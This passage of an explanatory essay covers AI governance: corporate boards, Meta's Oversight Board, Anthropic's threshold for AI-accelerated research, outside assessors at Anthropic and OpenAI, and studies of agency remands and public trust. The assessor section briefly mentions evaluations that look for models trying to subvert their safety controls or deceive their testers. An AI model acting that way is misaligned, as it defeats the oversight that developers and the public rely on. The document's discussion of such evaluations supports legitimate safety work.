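The board never cited safety as its reason for firing Altman, though former directors later said it was part of why candor mattered. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified about growing doubts that the nonprofit board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit business just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. WilmerHale's findings are compatible with these accounts, because directors can think a company's current products are safe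 and still fire a chief executive if they cannot rely on what he will tell them about the next ones. But Toner and McCauley lost their seats over the decision, and linking it to safety makes it look wiser, so their accounts are stronger evidence about candor, which the board cited at the time, than about safety.

### Meta's Oversight Board and the suspension of Donald Trump

Facebook, now called Meta, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. The Board's members are outside experts, and Meta funds it through a trust. After a user or Meta refers a case, a panel of the Board questions the company and writes a decision explaining the facts, Meta's reasons, the relevant rules and the panel's analysis. A majority of the whole Board must approve the decision before publication. Meta has promised to carry out the ruling on that case. The Board can also make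 wider recommendations in a policy advisory statement, as it did in the Trump case, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly but may reject them.

On January 7, 2021, the day after rioters attacked the US Capitol, Facebook suspended President Trump indefinitely. Two weeks later it asked the Oversight Board whether the suspension was right and requested recommendations on suspending political leaders, Engadget reported. In May the Oversight Board (2021) upheld the suspension because Trump's posts had encouraged and legitimized violence, but objected that an indefinite penalty with no clear criteria gave Facebook "total discretion" over when to lift it.

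The Oversight Board's *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR* lists Facebook's normal penalties, which were to remove a post, suspend an account for a fixed time or disable it permanently. Facebook had used none of these as its penalty on Trump's account. The Board called Facebook's choice "indeterminate and standardless" and gave the company six months to choose and justify a proportionate penalty consistent with its rules for other users. Trump remained suspended in the meantime.

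The Oversight Board sent the choice of penalty back to Facebook, much as a US court can return a decision to an agency while leaving it in force (remand without vacatur). If the Board had picked the penalty itself, Facebook would have been enforcing somebody else's reason. The Board accused Facebook of avoiding its responsibilities by imposing a vague penalty and then asking the Board to resolve the matter.

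Clegg (2021), Facebook's head of global affairs, noted in *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook's Decision to Suspend Donald Trump's Accounts* that the Board had not required Facebook to restore the accounts immediately or specified how long the penalty should last. In June the company announced a new scale of penalties for public figures who break its rules during unrest. It gave Trump the maximum, two years from January 7, after which experts would assess whether the risk to public safety had receded. Meta let him return in early 2023.

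Facebook wrote its standard after the conduct it was punishing, as the SEC had done in its second *Chenery* decision. Trump could not have known about the two-year maximum suspension in January 2021, but later politicians could. The Oversight Board had forced Facebook to publish a standard, though it had no power to write one itself.

The Board also could not make Facebook answer all its questions. It asked 46, and the company refused entirely to answer seven, including questions about how Facebook's design had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. This limit would matter more in AI safety. An outside board could object to a developer holding back a model "until further notice" after reading only the announcement, but it would need test results that only the developer has to judge whether a proposed condition for releasing the model was sound.

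### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets out in advance the thresholds, or conditions, that trigger safeguards. One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under the version in force since July 8, Anthropic meets it in either of two cases. Its models might become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company might "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving at double the earlier rate. In the second case, it must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research, not from factors such as more staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to produce even more acceleration.

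Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a company that normally increases its effective computing power ninefold in a year would have to increase it about 81-fold, because the ninefold growth would happen twice.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same risk report, where its central estimate was just under two. It thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible.

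METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's February report on this subject. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size, and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. It calculated from Anthropic's private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article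 whose byline also lists a bot, reported that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July. METR therefore objected less to the August conclusion than to how certain Anthropic had made it sound.

Meanwhile Anthropic was revising its prospectus, the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions. On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it admitted that this had already occurred and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a line saying that it had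 not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A day earlier, in a document about its new model Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

The change was mainly in Anthropic's finding. Its policy had allowed it to rely on expected progress since at least July 8, four months before the filing, so in November the company applied an existing rule and reached a different answer. It openly stated which part of the rule it was using, although Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page two days later.

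Anthropic's decision to rely on expectations about future models rests on an interpretation of the rule, and that interpretation was convenient for the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's broader assessment, also published on November 5, put Anthropic's recent progress at roughly twice the earlier pace, with a range from about 1.3 to 3. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published the next day, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's work that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence. By relying on future models, Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that its own data already showed this, or that its August report had been too confident.

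It also makes sense to rely on expectations because benchmark scores show a speedup only after the research that produced it, so a company that waits for them will add its safeguards late. Anthropic had a legal incentive to be accurate, because most of its directors must sign the filing and investors can sue over material misstatements. But these duties are to investors, who may care more about whether faster research will be profitable than about whether it is safe.

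Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or what had changed since November 2. METR said Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing some material, including forecasts about future models. In the invented example about trust, Anthropic would fall between the agencies that cited new evidence and those that cited none, because it may well have had new evidence that outsiders cannot see.

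Anthropic had less reason to avoid this finding than if the rule had required a pause. At this threshold, the company plans to log all its critical AI development work, have AI check the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment more systematically, and publish reports with outside review. It lists stricter measures only as recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them alone. When it filed the November amendment, it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

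### Safety committees and outside assessors

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is an independent oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in late 2025 that he could not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. If the committee has delayed a model, the public may not know about the decision or the reason for it.

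Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

Both companies have also begun admitting outside assessors. METR's terms at Anthropic changed within weeks. In a review for METR dated October 20, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of their text, though it did neither. For the assessment of research acceleration, METR saw much more of Anthropic's internal data, and Anthropic could redact non-public information.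 METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still cannot check METR's conclusions, but they know what kind of evidence is missing and why Anthropic removed it.

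OpenAI announced its own program on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. They publish their own reports, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their safety controls.

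Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect behavior such as deception. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce or its staff. It must approve each assessor, and it decides whether to grant any further access they request. The assessors cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. They can take disputes with the company over access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive their unredacted findings.

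| Assessor | What it can see | The company's control over publication | What it can disclose anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October 20 review | The internal August risk report | Veto and redaction of any part | The review terms and the absence of redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, November 5 assessment | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information | Whether redactions affected its findings |
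| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training, tests and internal use, within agreed limits | Redaction of confidential information and requests for delay | The conditions and limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests | Redaction requests and no results on internal-only models | Access it requested, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

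These arrangements can partly replace the administrative record that a company board does not have to keep. METR could compare what Anthropic wrote privately in August with what it told the public, much as the Supreme Court did with the government's papers in the census case. But the Court could block the government's decision, while METR could only publish its disagreement, and only because Anthropic had given it access. An assessor that depends on a company for access also has some reason not to offend it.

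OpenAI's program also changed what the company had promised. In September, Altman had said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow. Von Arx said only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

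OpenAI started the program with less access than Altman had promised in September, but did not announce the change or explain it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company presented the program as fulfilling commitments under a White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. Mowshowitz welcomed the program but thought the company was retreating. Transluce was more direct, writing in its own announcement that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee.

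## Counts of what happens after a court rejects an agency's reasons

Critics of strict review suspect that after a judge rejects an agency's reasons, the agency will usually reach the same result again, as the SEC did in the *Chenery* dispute. Since 1990 several scholars have tested this by counting cases. Their data come from immigration appeals, Interior Department rules and other ordinary government business. None of the data concern AI, and almost none concern rushed decisions.

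### How often the second decision differs

Administrative lawyers usually assume that a court's ruling controls what the agency does next. Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, tested this assumption on federal appeals. They warned that denying it would raise "dark and difficult questions" about whether government by agencies is compatible with the rule of law. Later scholars usually cite the study for its estimate that challengers won major changes after about 40 percent of remands. If that is right, a remand is often worth having, but most challengers who win one still don't get major changes.

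William Jordan, a law professor, looked only at rules, which bind a whole industry or the public rather than one party. According to Yackee and Yackee (2012) in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Jordan identified every rule that the D.C. Circuit sent back between 1985 and 1995 and traced what happened to each one. Agencies recovered at least part of their policy in all but five of the 61 cases, often fairly quickly by explaining the rule again. This is closer to what the critics suspect. But Jordan counted partial recoveries too, so a case in which a company ended up with a weaker rule could appear in the data as an agency success.

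The most detailed count covers individual immigration cases. In *Remand and Dialogue in Administrative Law*, Walker and Saywell (2021) used the Freedom of Information Act to get the decisions that immigration authorities made after appeals courts sent cases back for a new decision. The documents were heavily redacted, so research assistants matched them to court rulings by comparing dates and facts. They matched 213 of 239 cases, and two assistants independently coded each matched case.

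The immigrant won on a returned issue in about half of these cases, and officials denied relief in about a fifth. The rest were harder to classify, including the 16 percent of cases in which officials terminated or closed the proceedings. Winning on one issue does not always mean permission to stay, but an immigrant whose case went back had a real chance of a better result.

These immigrants were not typical. About 92 percent had lawyers after the remand, compared with fewer than two in five people in removal proceedings. Federal courts also review less than 2 percent of immigration decisions, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to reach that stage.

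Remands rarely led to prolonged litigation. By 2014, only 20 of the 239 cases had returned to an appeals court, and the agency won 14 of those. Some cases did drag on, such as the asylum case *Negusie*, which spent more than eleven years back at the agency after the Supreme Court returned it.

The ordinary delay would be a bigger problem for an AI developer. The immigration cases took an average of 2.2 years after the court's ruling, with a median of 1.6 years. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and was already assessing Mythos 5.2 in November. If a developer waited 18 months for a better decision about one model, its customers might no longer want that model.

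Walker and Saywell also found that the Board of Immigration Appeals discussed the court's reasoning in nearly 80 percent of its new decisions, and at length in nearly a quarter. In a separate study, Walker and a colleague interviewed senior officials at a dozen agencies' appeal bodies, who described discussing court rulings at meetings and training staff on them. These accounts are self-reported, but a ruling that changes how staff handle later cases has an effect that doesn't show up in a count of repeat decisions.

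That benefit depends on how many cases an agency decides. Immigration judges completed about 275,000 cases in 2019, while an agency may issue only two or three AI orders in a year. Its lawyers would have to apply the lesson to the next order, which might involve a different statute and a different kind of model.

An enforcement action against one AI company concerns a single party, like the immigration cases, but senior officials often care a great deal about the result, as with the rules in Jordan's study. Neither figure is a reliable guide to how such an action would end. The counts do rule out the strongest version of the criticism, that agencies repeat themselves after every remand.

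### Leaving the decision in force

Jordan's figures also matter to a court's choice of remedy, because the *Allied-Signal* test depends partly on how likely the agency is to justify its decision on a second try. Agencies seem fairly likely to do so for rules.

Courts sometimes leave a flawed decision in force while the agency reconsiders it, but less often than the attention to this remedy might suggest. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) studied the practice and issued a recommendation in 2013. Its *Remand Without Vacatur* reports that the D.C. Circuit had used the remedy in more than 70 decisions since 1970, involving over 20 agencies and subjects that included air pollution, telecommunications and national security. The court averaged fewer than two such decisions a year, though it had used the remedy increasingly often.

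The total does not show how many of those agencies later gave adequate reasons, or how long people were subject to a decision that a court had found deficient. It also covers few situations like Anthropic's, in which one company bears nearly all the burden of waiting.

The alternative remedy, cancelling the decision (vacatur), has become less certain. The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling in *Trump v. CASA* cast doubt on court orders that block a government policy for everyone, and the Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* suggests that vacatur may be on weaker legal ground as a result. This should matter more for a rule that covers every AI developer than for an order against one developer, because cancelling that order mainly helps that developer.

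### The judges who reject the reasons

Courts are supposed to apply arbitrary-and-capricious review the same way whatever the agency's politics. In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, Miles and Sunstein (2008) compared the votes of judges appointed by Democratic and Republican presidents. They concluded that politics did not dominate the votes, but that the evidence raised "grave doubts" about whether this review is a neutral safeguard against agencies' errors and biases.

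A follow-up article, *Depoliticizing Administrative Law* (Sunstein and Miles 2009), summarized wider evidence that Republican appointees were significantly more likely to strike down liberal agency decisions than conservative ones, and that Democratic appointees did the opposite. The pattern was strongest when all the judges on a panel were appointees of the same party, and it appeared under Presidents George H.W. Bush, Clinton and George W. Bush.

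Miles and Sunstein thought their results might justify softening the review. The law professor Peter Strauss (2008) disagreed, arguing that political voting might appear in this review without being caused by it. If so, judges who stopped asking agencies for good reasons would still vote politically on whatever question replaced that one.

The two rulings on Anthropic seem to fit the pattern only partly. Lin is a Biden appointee, and Katsas and Rao, who upheld the Pentagon's exclusion, are Trump appointees. But Henderson, who dissented in Anthropic's favor, is also a Republican appointee, and the two courts were reading different statutes. Averages over many votes cannot establish why a particular judge voted one way, but they give outsiders a reason to treat a single court's rejection of an agency's explanation as weaker evidence that the explanation was bad, especially when all the judges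 were appointed by the other party.

Formal rules of deference may also matter less than lawyers think. *Deference Realities* (Stiglitz 2026) examined about 500,000 published decisions by appeals courts and the Supreme Court and found no consistent link between how much deference courts officially owed agencies in a given period and how often agencies won. One possible reason is that people sue less readily when they expect judges to side with the government, so the weakest challenges disappear from the data. Agencies could then win at similar rates under strict and lenient rules, even if the rules affected what agencies dared to do.

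### Whether the demand for reasons slows agencies down

Even useful remands can do more harm than good if fear of them stops agencies from acting. In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that courts, the White House and Congress had made so many demands on agencies since the 1970s that rulemaking had "ossified". Agencies would delay rules, abandon them, never start them, or govern by informal means instead. Richard Pierce, another law professor, thought an agency would write few rules if it expected to spend five to ten years on a rule and then have only an even chance of winning in court.

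Yackee and Yackee tested these claims on the Interior Department, which regulates subjects as varied as endangered species, mining and free speech in national parks. They collected the 2,792 proposals that the department opened to public comment between 1950 and 1990 and matched them to the final rules. Because the critics date ossification to the mid-1970s, they compared rules proposed before 1976 with those proposed later.

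| Interior Department rules | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Completed rules that took no more than about 200 days | about 80% | about 40% |
| Completed rules that took no more than a year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |

The department kept making rules, issuing over 50 percent more proposals and final rules per year in the later period. It finished almost the same share of the rules it started, but it became slower, although only 17 rules took five years or more. Its proposals were also longer, which suggests that officials were explaining themselves more fully.

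Judges were probably not responsible for all of the delay. Even after 1975, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished virtually all its ordinary rules within a year, but fewer than 60 percent of its endangered species rules, which can involve difficult science and fierce politics. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of court rulings from that of White House review or new statutes, all of which increased at about the same time.

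Other tests have found little sign of ossification. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) used data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements might even speed rules up, though this effect could fade or reverse as a proposal got older. *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) describes an earlier study of 150 environmental rules, in which Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

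Pierce was not persuaded. In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a short version of the reply, he argued that one sensible way to judge whether rulemaking is "too slow" is to ask people who know whether agencies can still do their jobs, and that a "veritable army" of them consider ossification a serious problem. These experts may know things that the dates don't show. Yackee and Yackee measured from the publication of a proposal, so they left out the months or years of preparation before it. They also acknowledged that they could not detect rules that officials never proposed for fear of a lawsuit.

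An agency that avoids writing rules may turn to enforcement instead. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst studied the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which lost six of twelve court cases over its rules but only one over a recall. They found that it retreated from setting standards in advance and came to rely almost entirely on recalls. Their study covers only one agency, and a count by Connor Raso suggests that agencies don't often replace rules with informal guidance. At five agencies between 1996 and 2006, Raso found only about eight significant guidance documents for every hundred binding rules. But if AI regulators followed the highway agency's example, developers would learn the standard from orders against their competitors, which is less predictable than a rule that takes a long time to issue.

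Rulemaking is also a poor model for an emergency. Officials writing a rule have to answer the public's comments and show that they considered alternatives, which takes months. Lutnick had no comments to answer before he sent the June letter to Anthropic. The ossification studies measure the time it takes to complete a whole rule, so they don't show how long it takes to write down an honest reason for an urgent order.

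### A collection of cases in which judges doubted the government

US courts normally presume that officials have done their jobs properly, a principle called the presumption of regularity. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and colleagues, 2026) collects court cases since January 20, 2025, and sorts them by the kind of official conduct that led the government to lose the presumption. Just Security published the edition in March and updated it in October, and its description of the project refers to courts "no longer giving" the presumption.

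A collection of this kind cannot support that strong a claim. The compilers looked for cases in which judges had doubts, so a long list cannot show how often other judges accepted the government's account. Such a collection would include Lin's ruling that the Pentagon's reasons were pretextual but not the D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon. Measuring a decline in trust would also require similar figures for earlier administrations and the number of rulings that survived appeal.

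The collection is more useful as a record of what makes judges suspicious. A judge who has caught one agency giving a false explanation may examine the next agency's explanation more closely, even if it is honest.

A similar dataset for AI would have to include the orders companies obeyed without suing. For each order, researchers would need to record the stated ground and its date, any ground officials defended later, and what happened to the model in the meantime. They could start to replace the invented percentages in the earlier example about trust with real ones, although it may be years before there are enough AI orders to count.

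## Experiments on explanations, changed reasons and trust

The counts of court cases show what agencies and judges did, but not whether anyone believed the agencies. Experiments are better suited to that question, because a researcher can describe the same decision to randomly assigned groups, change only the explanation, and ask how much each group trusts the decision-maker. Researchers have run such experiments on government openness and on leaders who go back on their word. No published experiment appears to test an agency that keeps a restriction on an AI model but changes the reason for it, so the existing results apply to AI enforcement only by analogy.

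### Publishing the reasons for a decision

For *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,546 Dutch adults about the regulators of financial markets, schools and health care. Everyone read a short description of one regulator. A control group read nothing more, while the other participants also read that the regulator had caught an organization breaking the rules, given it a year to improve and then imposed a penalty. Some of these participants also learned how the regulator had reached its decision, its main reason (protecting vulnerable customers, patients or pupils), or both.

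People who read about the case trusted the regulator more than the control group did. The effect was small, accounting for about 2 percent of the variation in trust, and for the financial regulator it was not statistically significant. Overall, explaining why the regulator had imposed a penalty made no measurable difference to trust compared with reporting the penalty alone.

Only the schools inspectorate earned more trust when it gave its reason. It imposed a large fine that would cut a school's budget, and participants found this decision harder than the other two and agreed with it less. The researchers suggest that people examine the reasons for a decision more closely when they are inclined to oppose it. If so, reasons should matter most in contested cases, where agencies are most tempted to change them.

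The control group never learned that the regulator had punished anyone, so the other groups may have trusted the regulator more just because they approved of the penalty. The three regulators also paid for the data, and three of the coauthors worked for them, though the weak result on the financial regulator is probably not what a sponsor would have wanted.

A Swedish team found a clearer benefit from giving reasons. In *When does transparency generate legitimacy?*, De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues had people judge decisions made in schools. According to Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues, explaining the reasons for new rules of conduct made people more willing to accept them, while describing the deliberations did not. In a 2011 working paper, De Fine Licht and colleagues concluded that officials can gain much of this acceptance by carefully explaining a decision they took behind closed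 doors. Letting people watch the discussion worked better only when it was respectful and well argued.

That is encouraging for security agencies, which often have to deliberate in secret. But the officials in these experiments were giving their first explanation, so the results do not show that a second, different one would work as well. Transparency may also be less effective for AI safety. In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, de Fine Licht (2014) argues that it is less effective when a decision involves trade-offs over human life and death or well-being. An agency that explained how much risk of a deadly attack it would accept might lose support.

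Other studies have found weak or unexpected effects. *Regulators as guardians of trust*, a study with 5,303 respondents, found that trust in the industry rises modestly, and only under some conditions, when regulators disclose information about the companies they oversee. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020) reported two experiments that contradicted their expectations and called for a more critical look at the belief that transparency builds trust. Such results are hard to compare because researchers lack good measures of trust in regulators, according to the review *Measuring citizen trust in regulatory agencies*.

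### Whether any reason will do

If people respond to the mere presence of a reason, an agency could swap one reason for another with little consequence. A famous experiment seems to support the premise. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) asked 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university to let the experimenter go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, that the experimenter was in a rush, or an empty one, "because I have to make copies".

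When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 9 of 15 people agreed to the request with no reason, 14 of 15 agreed when they heard the empty reason, and 15 of 16 agreed when they heard the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, and so was asking a larger favor, 6 of 25 people agreed when they heard the empty reason, the same as with no reason, while 10 of 24 agreed when they heard the real one.

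Popular accounts often leave out the second half. The statistician Andrew Gelman traced one such account in a blog post, *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). Across both sizes of favor, 50 percent of people agreed when they heard the empty reason and 37.5 percent when they heard none. The difference of 12.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so chance could easily have produced it. Gelman thought the study was too noisy to be useful, but said its theory might be right.

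In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Valerie Folkes tried to replicate Langer's copying-machine study, though without copying its conditions exactly. People were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick", which suggests they were listening to the reason. Two further copying-machine studies, with 42 and 96 people, also failed to reproduce Langer's result. Langer and her coauthors replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

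Even taken at face value, the original experiment gives little support to an agency with a weak reason. The empty reason stopped working once the favor became inconvenient, and withdrawing a model from the market is a much bigger favor than waiting at a copier.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a program that recommended food and gave them no explanation, an empty one or a real one. They reported that the empty explanations may have produced about as much trust as the real ones. With only 30 people in three groups, the study could have missed a sizable difference.

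### Leaders who reverse course

Political scientists have studied broken commitments mostly in foreign policy. According to the theory of audience costs, voters punish a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down, and the prospect of punishment makes threats more believable abroad. In a 2007 survey experiment by Michael Tomz, backing down lowered approval of a hypothetical US president by 16 percentage points. In a later experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, 39 percent of people approved of a president who cited new information for backing down, compared with 33 percent for one who had stayed out from the start. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign of a penalty for backing down.

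These figures come from *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015), which extended the design to presidents who break a promise to stay out of a war. The 2,226 participants were recruited online and were younger, better educated and more often male than the US population. Everyone read about a country that invaded its neighbor. The president either threatened to send troops or promised to stay out, then either kept or reversed that position.

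| What the president first said | What the president did | Approval without new information | Approval with new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 53% | Not tested |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

Without new information, abandoning the threat made the president 22 points less popular, and breaking the promise to stay out made him 12 points less popular. With new information, the president who dropped the threat was 14 points more popular than the one who had stayed out all along, and the penalty for breaking the promise almost disappeared.

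An agency should not expect new evidence to help it as much as it helped the president in the survey. The survey stated as fact that the president had received the information, but in a real dispute the official makes that claim and the company may deny it. The survey also said that military experts agreed with the new course, which gave people a reason to like the outcome itself. In a follow-up, Levy and colleagues tested the two parts separately and found that each reduced the penalty, with the new intelligence reducing it slightly more. Chaudoin (2012) designed a survey experiment on trade barriers to address a similar problem, which is that people who seem to disapprove of a leader's inconsistency may simply dislike the policy.

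A leader may not need new evidence to reduce the penalty for backing down from a threat. *Is there a Trump effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) compared Presidents Trump and Obama and found that both were penalized less when the retreat was described as good for America. If a respectable justification is enough, the public may distinguish less sharply between changes made with and without new evidence than the invented probability example suggested it should.

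Leaders who back down also seem to suffer politically outside surveys. Miller (2015), in *You've Got to Know When to Fold 'Em*, analyzed more than 9,000 observations from 1919 to 1999 and found that leaders who gave in to another country's threats were generally more likely to lose office. Those leaders had also conceded something of value, so inconsistency cannot fully explain the higher risk.

### What people infer about the speaker

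People who hear a changed justification also have to decide what it reveals about the person giving it. Levy and colleagues asked the participants who had read about an unexplained reversal how likely it was that the president had received new information. They were 8 points more likely to assume so when the president sent troops after promising not to than when he abandoned a threat. An agency that restricts a model it had earlier left alone might get a similar benefit of the doubt, though nobody has tested that.

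Researchers disagree about what people doubt after a leader reverses a position. Levendusky and Horowitz found that judgments of the leader's competence were an important factor. Levy and colleagues found that competence had only limited and uneven effects, and that worries about whether other countries would believe future US promises mattered more. If the second result also holds for regulators, much of the damage from a changed reason would be to the credibility of the agency's next order, even if that order were very well justified.

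In all of these foreign policy experiments, however, the leader changed the decision and gave at most one explanation. When an agency's rationale shifts, the explanation changes but the decision stays the same. People might judge the agency more harshly, because a president who changes course on new information seems to be paying attention, while an agency that reaches the same result whatever the evidence seems to have made up its mind in advance. They might also be more lenient, because the agency has not broken a promise to act. These experiments do not show which reaction is more common.

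### Companies, investors and judges

Survey participants usually know little about the agency they are judging. Only 28 percent of the Dutch participants said they had a reasonably good idea of what the financial regulator does. A company facing an order, by contrast, knows its own product and can often check the agency's claims. Anthropic could tell that the Pentagon was wrong about Anthropic's ability to shut off an installed model, which the public could not have known from a news report.

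Companies also have reasons to misreport their beliefs. A developer suing an agency benefits from saying it has lost all trust in it, and one seeking a license benefits from saying the opposite. Companies' conduct is better evidence of their trust. If they trust an agency, they should tell it about security flaws early, as Amazon told officials about Fable 5, and developers should be willing to spend money on passing its tests. Companies also deal with the same officials for years, while a survey participant reads a few paragraphs about an agency and has no further contact with it.

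Investors care about how long a restriction will last and what it will cost. They may sell shares in a company without believing the official reason, or without hearing one, as Xiaomi's investors probably did. A changed reason could reassure them if they thought it meant the restriction would fail in court. A share price therefore reflects beliefs about both the agency's honesty and its chances in court.

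US judges must apply the *Chenery* rule and the presumption of regularity even when their own impression of an official suggests a different outcome. Even a large survey showing that the public forgives officials who change their reasons would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether an order would survive judicial review.

Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues raise a related point about their weak result for the financial regulator, which deals mainly with professionals and has little contact with ordinary citizens. AI enforcement agencies are in much the same position. The public still matters because voters choose the politicians who fund and direct the agencies, but it influences particular enforcement actions only indirectly.

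### The missing experiment

Several recent experiments are relevant to changes in official reasons, but none of them varied the reason given for restricting an AI model. Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025), in *Damage control*, tested five ways for a regulator to communicate after a regulatory failure, using 1,568 Danish participants. A 2025 experiment with 5,765 people in six countries, summarized in IDP's *O estilo de aplicação da lei influencia a confiança dos cidadãos*, examined how strict and punitive enforcement affects trust. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* records a 2025 replication, which confirmed that explaining an automated decision increases public trust but differed from the original study on whether making the system accessible also matters.

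An experiment that did so could use the invented order from the first section. Every participant would read about the March 3 order, the April finding about competitors' models, and then the agency's defense of the order in May. One group would read that the agency stands by its original reason. A second would read that the agency now relies on another danger, such as the model's advice on growing a pathogen, and cites new tests from April. The third would read about the same danger with no mention of new evidence.

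The second and third groups should read the new ground in the same words, so that only the evidence differs. The articles should be about equally long, in case readers respond to the amount of explanation. A fourth group could read that the new evidence exists but is classified, since officials in security cases will often say this.

Researchers should ask participants separately whether the agency had the right to issue the order, whether the company could have foreseen it, whether the first reason was the real one, and whether they would believe the agency's next order. To measure behavior as well as opinion, researchers could have each participant play a competing developer with a small sum of real money, which they can keep or spend on passing the agency's published security test. If Kydland and Prescott's argument applies, participants who have watched the agency change its reason should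 spend less.

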